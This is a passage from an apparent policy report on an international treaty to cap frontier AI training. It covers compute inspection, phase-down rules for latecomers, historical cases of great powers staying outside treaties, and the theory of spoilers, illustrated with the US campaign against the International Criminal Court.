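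This rule would be the easiest to inspect, because inspectors would mainly have to watch new training. They could count the chips in a data centre and calculate the most computation it could have done. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, it could perform at most about 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 90 days, more than 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from the same company. The same chips also process users' requests, so inspectors would need the operator's records to work out how much of the computation went into training.

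Inspectors would also have to tell old models from new ones. On the day of joining, companies could register a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code that is calculated from the model's file but does not reveal its contents. If inspectors later found a large model without a registered fingerprint, the company would have to explain it.

Under a **fixed 2028 cut-off**, the United States would have to retire every model above 1 unit that its companies had trained since January 2028. Waiting would gain it only three years of use, and a company that expected its government to join would hesitate to pay for a model it would soon have to delete. But this deterrent would weaken with each year the United States stayed out. By 2031 American businesses and armed forces might depend on the 125-unit models, and the country could end up like India, which would have to give up what it has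 built in order to join. Companies might also expect the founders to relent.

Copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty too closely would instead reward delay. Its cut-off date determines which states may have nuclear weapons but does not limit how many they build later. If an AI treaty gave a similar status to the countries that led in 2028, the United States could wait until 2031 and join with everything it had trained by then, as France and China did with their warheads.

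Inspectors could not verify that a company had deleted a model, because they could watch staff erase the known copies but could not rule out another. Even a very large model is a file of perhaps several terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives, and copying it might leave no trace that inspectors could find. South Africa's uranium production, by contrast, left a record that inspectors could compare with the remaining stock. Inspectors could more plausibly detect large-scale use of a banned model, which would need many chips and a lot of electricity, but a small group could still use a hidden copy.

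Under a **declared stock with a phase-down**, the United States would declare every model above the cap, including its training date, its compute and who held copies. It would train no more such models and would retire the existing ones in steps, starting with the largest. The schedule in the table is generous. American companies would reach the cap in 2034, six years after companies in the founding countries, so a three-year delay in joining would have gained them six years above the cap. Each further year of delay would add another year to the phase-down.

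A phase-down of fixed length would remove this extra reward. If every latecomer had one year, a state that delayed joining for three years would gain four years above the cap. Chemical weapons needed a longer schedule because states had to build destruction plants. Under the convention's annex on the *Order of destruction*, founders had to destroy only 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons in the first three years and 20 per cent in the first five. Deleting a model takes minutes, so the phase-down only needs to give customers time to switch to another one.

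Inspectors would depend on the declaration, as they did in Syria, and would have little outside information to check it against. Epoch AI's counts of large models cover only announced models, so a model kept for internal use would not appear. Its estimates of total compute are more useful because inspectors could compare a company's chips with the training and other work it declared, and ask about any large gap. But if the company had not kept detailed records from 2028 to 2030, inspectors would have nothing to examine. The treaty could reduce this problem by offering a longer phase-down only to latecomers whose companies had preserved records while outside. No rule could recall a model that a company had already published for anyone to download.

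Voting rights would matter too, because members would probably revise the cap as technology changed. If the United States had a full vote from the first day, it could press to raise the cap before it had to retire its largest models. The treaty could withhold its vote on the cap until the phase-down was complete, much as the OPCW's members made Syria's vote depend on its conduct.

A one-year phase-down looks like the best of these rules, since a president could accept it more easily than immediate deletion and it would limit the reward for waiting. The founders might have to lengthen the phase-down to win an American signature, and if Washington expected that, it would have another reason to wait.

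## What happened to earlier agreements that a great power stayed out of?

Founders that soften an accord's terms to win an American signature are betting that the United States will eventually join. It has joined one of the five well-known agreements below, which were concluded between 1919 and 1997, and that took 50 years. The five agreements had very different outcomes.

| Agreement | Why the United States stayed out | What it did next | Did it join? | What became of the agreement |
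|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919 | Senators opposed a duty to defend other countries, and the president refused their conditions | Made a separate peace and worked with some League bodies | No; it joined the United Nations in 1945 | Began work in 1920, failed to stop the wars of the 1930s, dissolved in 1946 |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, 1925 | The army's gas service, chemists and veterans lobbied against it | Kept its weapons but promised not to use gas first | Yes, in 1975 | In force since 1928; some parties broke it |
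| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Senators doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and that warheads would stay reliable | Stopped testing voluntarily | Signed, never ratified | Not in force, but tests became rare |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, 1997 | It set no limits for developing countries | Signed, then repudiated it in 2001 | No; it joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 | In force from 2005; members met their targets while world emissions rose |
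| Landmine ban, 1997 | Negotiators refused exceptions, including one for Korea | Largely stopped using mines, while its policy changed with each president | No | In force since 1999; 162 parties, after five withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 |

### Two failures in the Senate

President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the rules of the League of Nations, the first worldwide organisation for keeping the peace, as part of the Treaty of Versailles with Germany. He took no senators to the peace talks, and the Republicans, who had won control of the Senate in 1918, thought the country would give up too much sovereignty by joining the League, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. They particularly disliked a promise to protect other members against aggression. Under a reservation that the Senate adopted by 54 votes to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*), the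 United States would have had no duty to defend another country's territory with troops or trade measures.

Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader, offered to join on conditions. The resolution printed in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) would have bound the United States only if at least three of the four main allies accepted his reservations in writing. Wilson told his supporters to vote against it. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with fourteen reservations by 39 votes to 55, and then without reservations by 38 to 53, according to the United States Senate. Most senators had therefore voted to join, either with or without reservations. In March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 votes to 35, but fell seven votes short of the required two thirds.

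The United States then made its own peace with Germany in 1921, claiming the victors' rights under Versailles without taking on the duties of League membership. American experts took part in League work on health, drugs and disarmament. Without the United States, the League settled several small disputes in the 1920s, but it could not stop the major powers that attacked their neighbours in the 1930s.

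It is hard to say how much the American absence contributed to the League's failure. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted trade with Italy but left out oil, partly because American companies could have supplied it anyway. Britain and France also feared pushing Italy into war, and their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer it much of Ethiopia. Japan and Italy were permanent members of the League's Council when they attacked China and Ethiopia. Both later left the League, as did Germany. Their departures fit a pattern in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which analysed departures from international organisations between 1815 and 2014. One member's withdrawal often had no effect on an organisation's survival, but several withdrawals made its collapse more likely.

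Twenty-five years after the last League vote, the Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2. President Franklin Roosevelt had put senators from both parties on the American delegation, and the Charter gave the United States a veto over enforcement. In effect, the country joined late by helping to write a replacement that met its old objection.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is the only one of the five original agreements that the United States eventually joined. It bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had helped start the negotiations and signed at once, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups campaigned against ratification. In December 1926 the protocol's supporters in the Senate gave up without a vote.

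For decades afterwards the United States mostly kept to a rule it had refused to accept. Roosevelt promised in 1943 that American forces would use gas only if an enemy used it first. The United States could still keep its stocks under this promise, as it could have under the protocol, which bans only the use of these weapons. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam later caused a dispute. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with the United States against, for a resolution whose definition of banned chemicals covered both.

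President Richard Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate in 1970 but insisted that it did not cover tear gas and herbicides, and the Foreign Relations Committee refused to proceed on those terms. The deadlock ended in December 1974, when President Gerald Ford's administration renounced the first use of both in war, with some exceptions, as a matter of national policy. The Senate then consented unanimously. The protocol's text had not changed, but joining had become easier for the United States because Nixon had already given up biological weapons and the last American combat troops had left Vietnam in March 1973. By contrast, the members of the law of the sea convention changed their treaty for the United States, which still has not ratified it.

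Whether a country had joined the Geneva Protocol was a poor guide to whether it used gas. Italy was a party when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and so was Iraq when it used gas against Iran in the 1980s. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. The main armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War all had gas but did not use it on the battlefield, largely because each feared retaliation. That threat would have existed without the protocol, though the protocol may also have helped.

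### Entry rules that gave holdouts leverage

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries only. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It opposed any agreement that would bind the United States to cut emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to consent. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed it, giving the same two objections.

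The US refusal to ratify almost stopped the Kyoto Protocol from entering into force. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, which left 63.9. Russia accounted for 17.4 per cent, so without it the others could reach only 46.5. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, could not have blocked the protocol alone, because the rest would still have had 55.4. Once Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also refused, Japan's ratification became essential too, because the remaining countries had only 53.3 per cent without it.

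Russia was able to win concessions in return for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In November 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the EU concluded its part of the talks on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would speed up ratification. It ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia gave up very little in return. Its target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by roughly a third when the Soviet economy collapsed.

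Every country that kept a binding Kyoto Protocol target for 2008 to 2012 met it, though some bought credits from others and several owed their success to the collapse of Eastern bloc economies in the 1990s. Canada had withdrawn. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without limits. Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period, objecting that large emitters had none. The amendment creating that period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. The protocol's most lasting result may be the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005 and still operates under EU law.

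The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, gave many more states the power to block it. It enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear weapons or nuclear reactors have ratified it. Several nuclear powers wanted this rule so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside while others gave up testing. India objected to the rule and blocked agreement in the UN's disarmament conference, which works by consensus, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly in September 1996. Because India is one of the 44, the rule still lets it keep the treaty from entering into force.

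The United States was the first to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect are now missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia had ratified in 2000. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that Russian officials described the revocation as a response to the American failure to ratify.

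The ban has nevertheless been remarkably successful for a treaty that is not in force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. All the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed it.

It is hard to credit the treaty with all of that. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. Both countries had carried out hundreds of tests and could maintain their warheads with simulations and laboratory experiments. States that still needed tests would naturally refuse to sign, so signing may reveal a government's intentions without changing them. The treaty probably did make it more embarrassing to resume testing, and it gave other governments a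 standard to cite.

It also produced a monitoring network that already operates, although the treaty is not yet in force. More than 90 per cent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are running, and the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, told Kommersant that Russia runs 32 of these sites and still sends their data to Vienna.

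On-site inspections, however, cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. Floyd said that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500 tonnes of TNT needed to identify the cause with confidence. China denied the claim. If the treaty had been in force for both countries, Washington could have requested an inspection. Without one, the accusation remains unproven, and a government that wants to resume testing can still cite it.

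The restraint may not last. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, although it was unclear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Later that year the United States cast the only vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee against a resolution supporting the treaty. Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated in November 2026 that Moscow would answer an American test with proportionate measures, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026).

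### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

Canada and its allies avoided such vetoes when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They worked outside the UN disarmament conference and let the treaty take effect once any 40 countries had ratified it. At the final talks in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for mines defending South Korea and several years to replace its other mines. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) counts 122 signatories over two days that December. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

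American policy then changed repeatedly. Clinton said in 1998 that the United States would join by 2006 if its forces had found alternatives, and Bush abandoned that aim in 2004. President Barack Obama limited the use of mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 Biden agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban.

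American conduct on mines changed less than American policy. The United States had used almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and it became the largest funder of mine clearance. But it had not joined the treaty, so it had no duty to continue. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the campaign against mines, lists the United States among the states that "possibly" used mines recently, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

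The greatest damage to the ban came from Russia, another great power that never joined. It has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty, the first countries to do so. Poland, whose withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says it has no right to do.

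The mine ban still has 162 parties, with 35 states outside it, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. But the parties differ in how much they need mines. The Marshall Islands loses nothing by giving them up, while the five states that left were among the parties most likely to need them. The treaty lasted a quarter of a century without the United States because few of its members expected to fight the United States, and it began to lose members when another outsider threatened them.

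### What the statistics add

A great power's absence may not slow ratification by every country. *Cooperation by Treaty* (Milewicz and Snidal, 2016) studied 66 prominent treaties adopted between 1945 and 2008, on subjects from human rights to weapons. It found that countries that were both powerful and economically independent of the United States supported treaties most strongly when the United States did not lead. The paper's explanation is that such countries can then shape the rules themselves. Weaker or more dependent countries have less influence over a treaty and are more exposed to American pressure.

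Milewicz and Snidal's appendix lists 66 treaties, of which the United States had ratified 29. It ratified 21 within about six years of their adoption and the other eight after ten to 40 years. It had not ratified the remaining 37, although many were recent and it has since joined at least two, including a convention on nuclear terrorism. Thirty-three of the 37 had entered into force anyway, so American absence rarely kept a treaty from taking effect. The test ban is unusual because it cannot take effect without American ratification.

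The statistical model covers 152 states from 1949 to 2000 and estimates how quickly each ratified treaties. It includes 2,123 ratifications of treaties that the United States avoided. The effect of a country's power depends on its independence score, which has a maximum of 1 and is lower the more the country's trade depends on the United States relative to American dependence on it. The published coefficients imply that, among fully independent countries, one extra point on an index of power running from 0.12 to 2.8 more than doubled the rate of ratification. At an independence score of 0.5, the same extra point cut the rate to about a third. One point is a very large difference, however, and the gap in power between typical countries would raise the rate by closer to a tenth at full independence.

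The finding held when Milewicz and Snidal allowed for the fact that European countries join more treaties anyway. It was weaker in a separate set of 255 environmental agreements, where the estimates pointed in the same direction but mostly were not statistically significant. They attribute the weaker result to the milder content of those agreements, which countries ratified much faster. An AI accord with real limits would probably resemble the contentious treaties.

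American participation can also attract other countries. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (Campbell, Marrs and colleagues, 2019) modelled how one country's ratification of an environmental treaty affected the chances of another's between 1972 and 2000. The data included 198 treaties, according to Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019). When the American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 was removed from the model, Russia's estimated probability of ratifying by 2000 fell from 85 per cent to about 40. Influence often travelled indirectly, with some countries following others that had followed the United States.

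That number is striking for a rival power, but Campbell and colleagues describe their results as correlations consistent with influence, not proof of it. The United States and Russia may both have ratified because the convention imposed few specific duties, and it would be hard to distinguish that from one country persuading the other using a model of past ratifications. *Soft balancing, binding or bandwagoning*, a study of treaties in the Americas between 1946 and 2015, also found that other states joined more when the United States took part, provided they did not see it as a threat.

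These results are compatible, since countries that depend on the United States or follow its lead may wait for it, while strong and independent ones may see its absence as an opportunity. For AI, the second group would include the EU and probably China. So far the EU is the only one to have ratified the Council of Europe's convention, and China has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Strong states may make competing agreements when the United States stays out. The study by Milewicz and Snidal could not show this because it looked at treaties one at a time.

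### Famous cases are not a sample

The five cases became famous largely because the United States stayed out or because the consequences were dramatic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* places the League vote fifth in a list of worst decisions. No one compiles such lists for the treaty on migratory species, which has worked since 1983 without American membership. Judging only by the League would lead a reader to overestimate the damage an absent power does, while judging only by the landmine ban before 2022 would lead them to underestimate it.

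The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all five agreements had enough support for negotiators to finish a text. Governments abandon some proposals early because a great power would refuse them, leaving no treaty to study. They dilute others until the great power accepts, and the result then counts as a success for participation. Milewicz and Snidal's list has the same limitation, since it contains only adopted and prominent treaties. The 33 that took effect without the United States are therefore evidence about agreements that other countries still considered worth having.

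Great powers tend to reject agreements that would demand a lot of them, and those agreements would be hard to enforce whoever joined. A poor record among treaties without the United States would therefore not prove that its absence caused the failures. Only a few comparisons within a single treaty, such as between the emissions of countries inside and outside the Kyoto Protocol, come close to isolating the effect, and even those countries differed in other ways.

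Proposals for AI treaties often draw on agreements that great powers helped to found. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the exit terms of eight arrangements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, two arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the ozone agreements. Seven of the eight had at least two great powers as founders. The exception is the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. These precedents are useful for designing an agreement that the United States and China have already decided to make, but they offer little evidence about what happens if one of them refuses.

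### Which features carry over to AI

The domestic obstacles in these cases apply most directly to AI. A two-thirds majority in the Senate is as difficult to obtain as it was in 1920, and an industry that sees a threat to its work can still block a treaty without winning a vote, as the chemists did in 1926. The Trump administration objects to global governance itself, much as the Senate objected to the League, so a better text on safety testing would not satisfy it. In 1945, Roosevelt's approach overcame the Senate's objection by including senators in the negotiations and giving the United States a veto in the United Nations. China would certainly demand a veto too, and an AI agency that both could block might seldom act against either.

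Entry rules would matter for an AI treaty too. If the treaty named the United States and China as required members, either could keep it from taking effect, and each could cite the other's absence, as Russia did. A rule based on shares could also give one country a veto. If the treaty needed members with 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the United States had more than 45 per cent, it could block the treaty even if the treaty did not name it.

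Dangerous AI development is far harder to detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and gas and mines leave victims whom doctors and journalists can find. Training a dangerous model produces no comparable signal outside the data centre, apart from the chips and electricity it uses. Even with a network built to detect nuclear tests, governments could not settle what happened at Lop Nor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use nuclear precedents, notes that they turn to norms, transparency and contacts between experts where formal verification looks impossible. Such measures supported the halt in nuclear testing, but the countries concerned could also check on each other.

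The United States could also follow several of these rules from outside the agreements without giving up much. By the 1990s it had little need for nuclear tests and few uses for landmines, and its generals had seen little value in gas for decades. Frontier AI is different because the leading country expects large gains from continuing to develop it. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning an AI race might still do better by joining a treaty, if it thought catastrophe likely enough and the prize not too large. A government that doubted the danger would stay out and, unlike the United States with landmines, would probably continue the prohibited work.

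Of the five cases, Kyoto is closest to an AI accord in one respect, because restraint by members gave outsiders a competitive advantage. But each tonne of carbon that Kyoto's members did not emit helped a little, whatever the United States did. Some AI rules would also help without every country taking part. If a country requires tests before companies can sell a model there, its own users gain some protection even when other countries have no such rule. A ban on training models above a certain capability has much less value if one absent power can build them, because a single escaped or stolen model could harm everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a ban of this kind, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a weapon that already exists, while its own aim is to prevent a threat from ever existing.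 Nuclear diplomacy could survive France and China joining the treaty more than two decades late, but a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would fail the first time anyone broke it.

The successful cases of a great power joining late took decades, while the computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown fivefold a year. Governments that want an AI treaty could start reporting incidents and training inspectors before it takes effect, much as the test ban's members built their monitoring network without American ratification. Russia kept its stations running even after revoking its own ratification. But these governments would need information from inside American and Chinese companies, whereas a seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an event in China without China's permission.

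## When does an absent state become a spoiler?

An absent state becomes a spoiler when it interferes with other states' efforts to sign or follow an AI treaty. A government that only keeps foreign inspectors out of its companies makes the treaty less useful, but other states can still sign and follow it. Members can leave such a government alone and invite it again later, but a spoiler may wreck the agreement while they wait.

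### Spoilers in civil wars

The term "spoiler" comes from research on civil wars, where the American political scientist Stephen Stedman set out the idea in a 1997 article. In a later version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), Stedman defines spoilers as leaders and parties who see an emerging peace as a threat to their power, interests or world view, and who use violence to undermine it. Until two sides have publicly committed to a deal, the parties are combatants rather than spoilers, because there are no peace terms to undermine.

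Stedman sorted spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as security for its followers. His example is RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, which disarmed and accepted losing an election after the UN had met some expensive demands. A total spoiler, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, wants all the power and will not change its aims. A greedy spoiler asks for more when it has little to lose and for less when the risk is high. Stedman put the Angolan rebel movement UNITA in this group. It signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost the election the following year and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died.

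UNITA was also an inside spoiler, because it had signed the agreement it broke. Inside spoilers usually act by stealth, since they want the others to keep honouring the deal. Outside spoilers have no such reason to hide, and in civil wars they tend to use open violence. Treaties have inside spoilers too. The Soviet Union helped found the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own germ warfare programme.

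Mediators can respond to a spoiler in three ways. Inducement means giving the spoiler some of what it wants. Socialisation means setting standards of behaviour and steadily rewarding or punishing the spoiler according to them. Coercion covers threats, force and what Stedman calls the "departing train", in which the others go ahead on a fixed timetable and leave the spoiler behind. He recommends inducement for limited spoilers, socialisation for greedy ones, and force or the departing train for total ones.

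Choosing the wrong response can be disastrous. Stedman complains that mediators offer inducements almost by default. They kept offering UNITA a place in negotiations after it had returned to war. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out the peace accords. The threat put pressure on him but encouraged the Hutu extremists outside the accords, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. Likewise, members of a treaty gain nothing by threatening to exclude a state that wants to be out.

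The analogy is weakest on coercion. In Stedman's cases, success or failure depended on the conduct of outside powers and organisations, which he calls the custodians of peace. They were usually far richer and better armed than the spoiler, even when they were reluctant to use that strength. No custodian has that advantage over the United States or China.

### Type, opportunity and the label itself

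Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major challenged this approach in a 2007 article, arguing that what a party can get away with explains spoiling better than its type does. *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay that summarises the debate, describes their view as the reverse of Stedman's. On this view, any faction will become greedy if it thinks it can change the situation alone at an acceptable risk, so mediators should study the balance of power before the parties' character.

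Stedman's greedy spoiler already behaves as Greenhill and Major expect everyone to behave, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They disagree about whether Stedman's other two types exist. The Khmer Rouge is evidence for Stedman, since it kept fighting long after its prospects had collapsed.

The history of seabed mining better fits Greenhill and Major's emphasis on opportunity. The United States has opposed the international mining rules since 1982, and its legal position had hardly changed by 2025. But its opposition did little damage until that year, when a company was ready to apply for a permit.

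Another objection is that "spoiler" is a label a deal's supporters apply to its opponents. Newman and Richmond (2006) point out in *Peace Building and Spoilers* that a party may reasonably object to unfair terms, and may obstruct a process to improve it. In 1982 supporters of the law of the sea convention could have called the United States a spoiler. In 1994 they rewrote the mining rules to meet its objections, so some of the supposed spoiling had been bargaining. But Newman and Richmond warn that mediators who make concessions to keep a process going give others a reason to obstruct it.

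### How a state can undermine a treaty

Governments rarely use violence against a treaty, so Stedman's definition of a spoiler has to be broader here. Later writers on civil wars have already extended it to non-violent methods such as stalling. Five methods matter most for treaties.

| Method | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking consensus | India stopped the UN disarmament conference from agreeing the nuclear test ban in 1996 | Supporters move to a body that votes |
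| Diluting the text | The United States tried to remove references to the International Criminal Court from UN resolutions | Other states vote the changes down |
| Setting up a rival forum | The United States and seven allies made their own arrangement on seabed mining in 1984 | Members of the forum get what they wanted from the original treaty |
| Pressing other states not to join or comply | Washington asked other governments to promise never to hand Americans to the court | States value the treaty more than the favour |
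| Racing ahead | Russia has used landmines on a vast scale since 2022, and five of its neighbours have left the ban | Members do not need the banned weapon |

The seabed arrangement did not last. All seven allies joined the law of the sea convention between 1994 and 1998, after other states had revised it, leaving the United States as the only member of the arrangement outside the convention.

How far an absent state can dilute a text depends heavily on the voting rule. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the court, the United States has used its veto in the Security Council to remove references to the court. It has no veto in the General Assembly's human rights committee, where other members rejected its amendments and adopted the resolutions. The United States then abstained on texts it normally supports, about North Korea, Myanmar and Russian-occupied Ukraine, because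 they mentioned the court.

A great power can also work through a state that depends on it. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* argues that governments that intervene in a civil war keep influencing their wartime ally after the peace agreement. A treaty member that relies on a great power for weapons or trade is open to the same influence.

Racing ahead is the hardest method to judge. Russia laid mines to stop Ukrainian troops and would have done so even if the mine ban had never existed, but its neighbours still left the ban. A state can therefore ruin an agreement without being a spoiler in any useful sense, and offering it better terms would achieve nothing.

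For treaties, then, a state is a spoiler when an agreement or a serious negotiation exists, the state makes it harder for others to conclude or keep that agreement among themselves, and it does so because of the agreement. Declining to sign does not meet the second condition. The third is harder to establish because governments don't publish their motives, but it helps to ask whether the state would have acted the same way without the agreement.

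### The United States and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Governments adopted its statute in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against. Washington objected above all to the court's power to try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. An American soldier accused of a war crime in Afghanistan, which joined in 2003, could face trial even though the United States had never consented to the court's jurisdiction.

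American officials see this as binding a state to a treaty it never joined. The court's defenders answer that any country can try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, and that members have handed this power to a shared court. The statute places no duty on the American government to surrender anyone, but it exposes individual Americans to prosecution, which is enough for Washington to object.

When President Bill Clinton had the statute signed in 2000, he advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until other governments had met American concerns. The letter of May 2002 ended any duties the signature had created. Up to this point the United States had made decisions only about its own obligations, so it was a holdout and not a spoiler.

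The United States became a spoiler that summer. As the court was about to start work, Washington asked the Security Council for a permanent exemption for American nationals. It threatened to veto the renewal of peacekeeping in Bosnia and elsewhere if the Council refused, according to Global Issues' *United States and the International Criminal Court*. The Council settled on a one-year exemption for peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court, and renewed it once. In 2004, after photographs had shown American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Washington dropped its request for another year because it lacked the votes.

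Congress meanwhile passed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which cut off military aid to many of the court's members. The act exempted NATO countries, some other allies and any country that signed a bilateral non-surrender agreement, a promise not to hand Americans to the court without Washington's consent. The State Department eventually counted about 100 of these agreements. Lawyers still argue about whether the court's statute permits members to make them.

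Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, used this campaign to study whether treaties change how states behave. Ordinary treaty records cannot settle this, because members usually comply, but perhaps only because governments join treaties whose rules they would have followed anyway. Here the United States made it harder for states to keep a promise they had already made. American power and the threat to military aid explain some of the signatures. But many governments that refused spoke of the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their word. Kelley concludes that treaties constrain states as well as attracting those that already agree with the rules.

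Governments can hide their motives behind public explanations, so their stated reasons are weaker evidence than their refusals. Kenya and South Africa both lost military aid for refusing. *The Power of the Weak State*, a thesis on African countries under this pressure, attributes their resistance to institutions at home and abroad that leaders could use to hold out. Botswana's government signed, but admitted it only after days of denials, according to a 2003 magazine report in Kelley's bibliography.

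The US campaign against the International Criminal Court did not stop the court from growing. Simmons (2009) points out in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* that more than half of the world's states had joined eight years after the first ratification in 1999, although the United States, Russia, China and India all opposed the court. The campaign also hurt the United States. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the loss of military ties in Latin America to shooting oneself in the foot, and Congress lifted the restrictions over the next two years.

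The United States had a limited aim in those years, in Stedman's sense. It specifically demanded protection for personnel from non-member countries serving in Darfur, Sudan. Once the Security Council's 2005 resolution included that protection, the United States stopped obstructing and let the Council refer the atrocities there to the court.

The later sanctions went further. In 2020, after judges authorised an investigation that could include American conduct in Afghanistan, the Trump administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor. President Joe Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. Trump issued a new order in February 2025, three months after the court sought the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to Human Rights Watch, the administration has since sanctioned judges, prosecutors, non-governmental groups and the court itself, and has vowed to dismantle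 it "brick by brick".

By then Washington was protecting Israeli officials as well as its own, and punishing people for doing work the members had given them. This fits the definition of a spoiler better than anything the United States did in 2002. Its aim is total if the vow is serious. If it would lift the sanctions once the court dropped the Israeli and American cases, its aim is still limited but has expanded, as with Stedman's greedy type. Greenhill and Major would look at the means the United States has. It can seriously harm a judge in The Hague because banks around the world avoid people on its sanctions lists.

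Heritage Foundation's *How the U.S. Should Respond to the ICC's Decision to Investigate Americans* sets out the consistent American defence that the United States never consented to the court's jurisdiction and rejected it from the beginning. The United States had also arranged with the Afghan government, before Afghanistan joined the court, that only the United States could try American personnel there. This is a respectable argument for refusing to surrender Americans, but it does little to justify sanctions on officials who investigate other countries' nationals at the request of the court's members.

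### Blocking from inside: autonomous weapons in Geneva

The United States, Russia and Israel all belong to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

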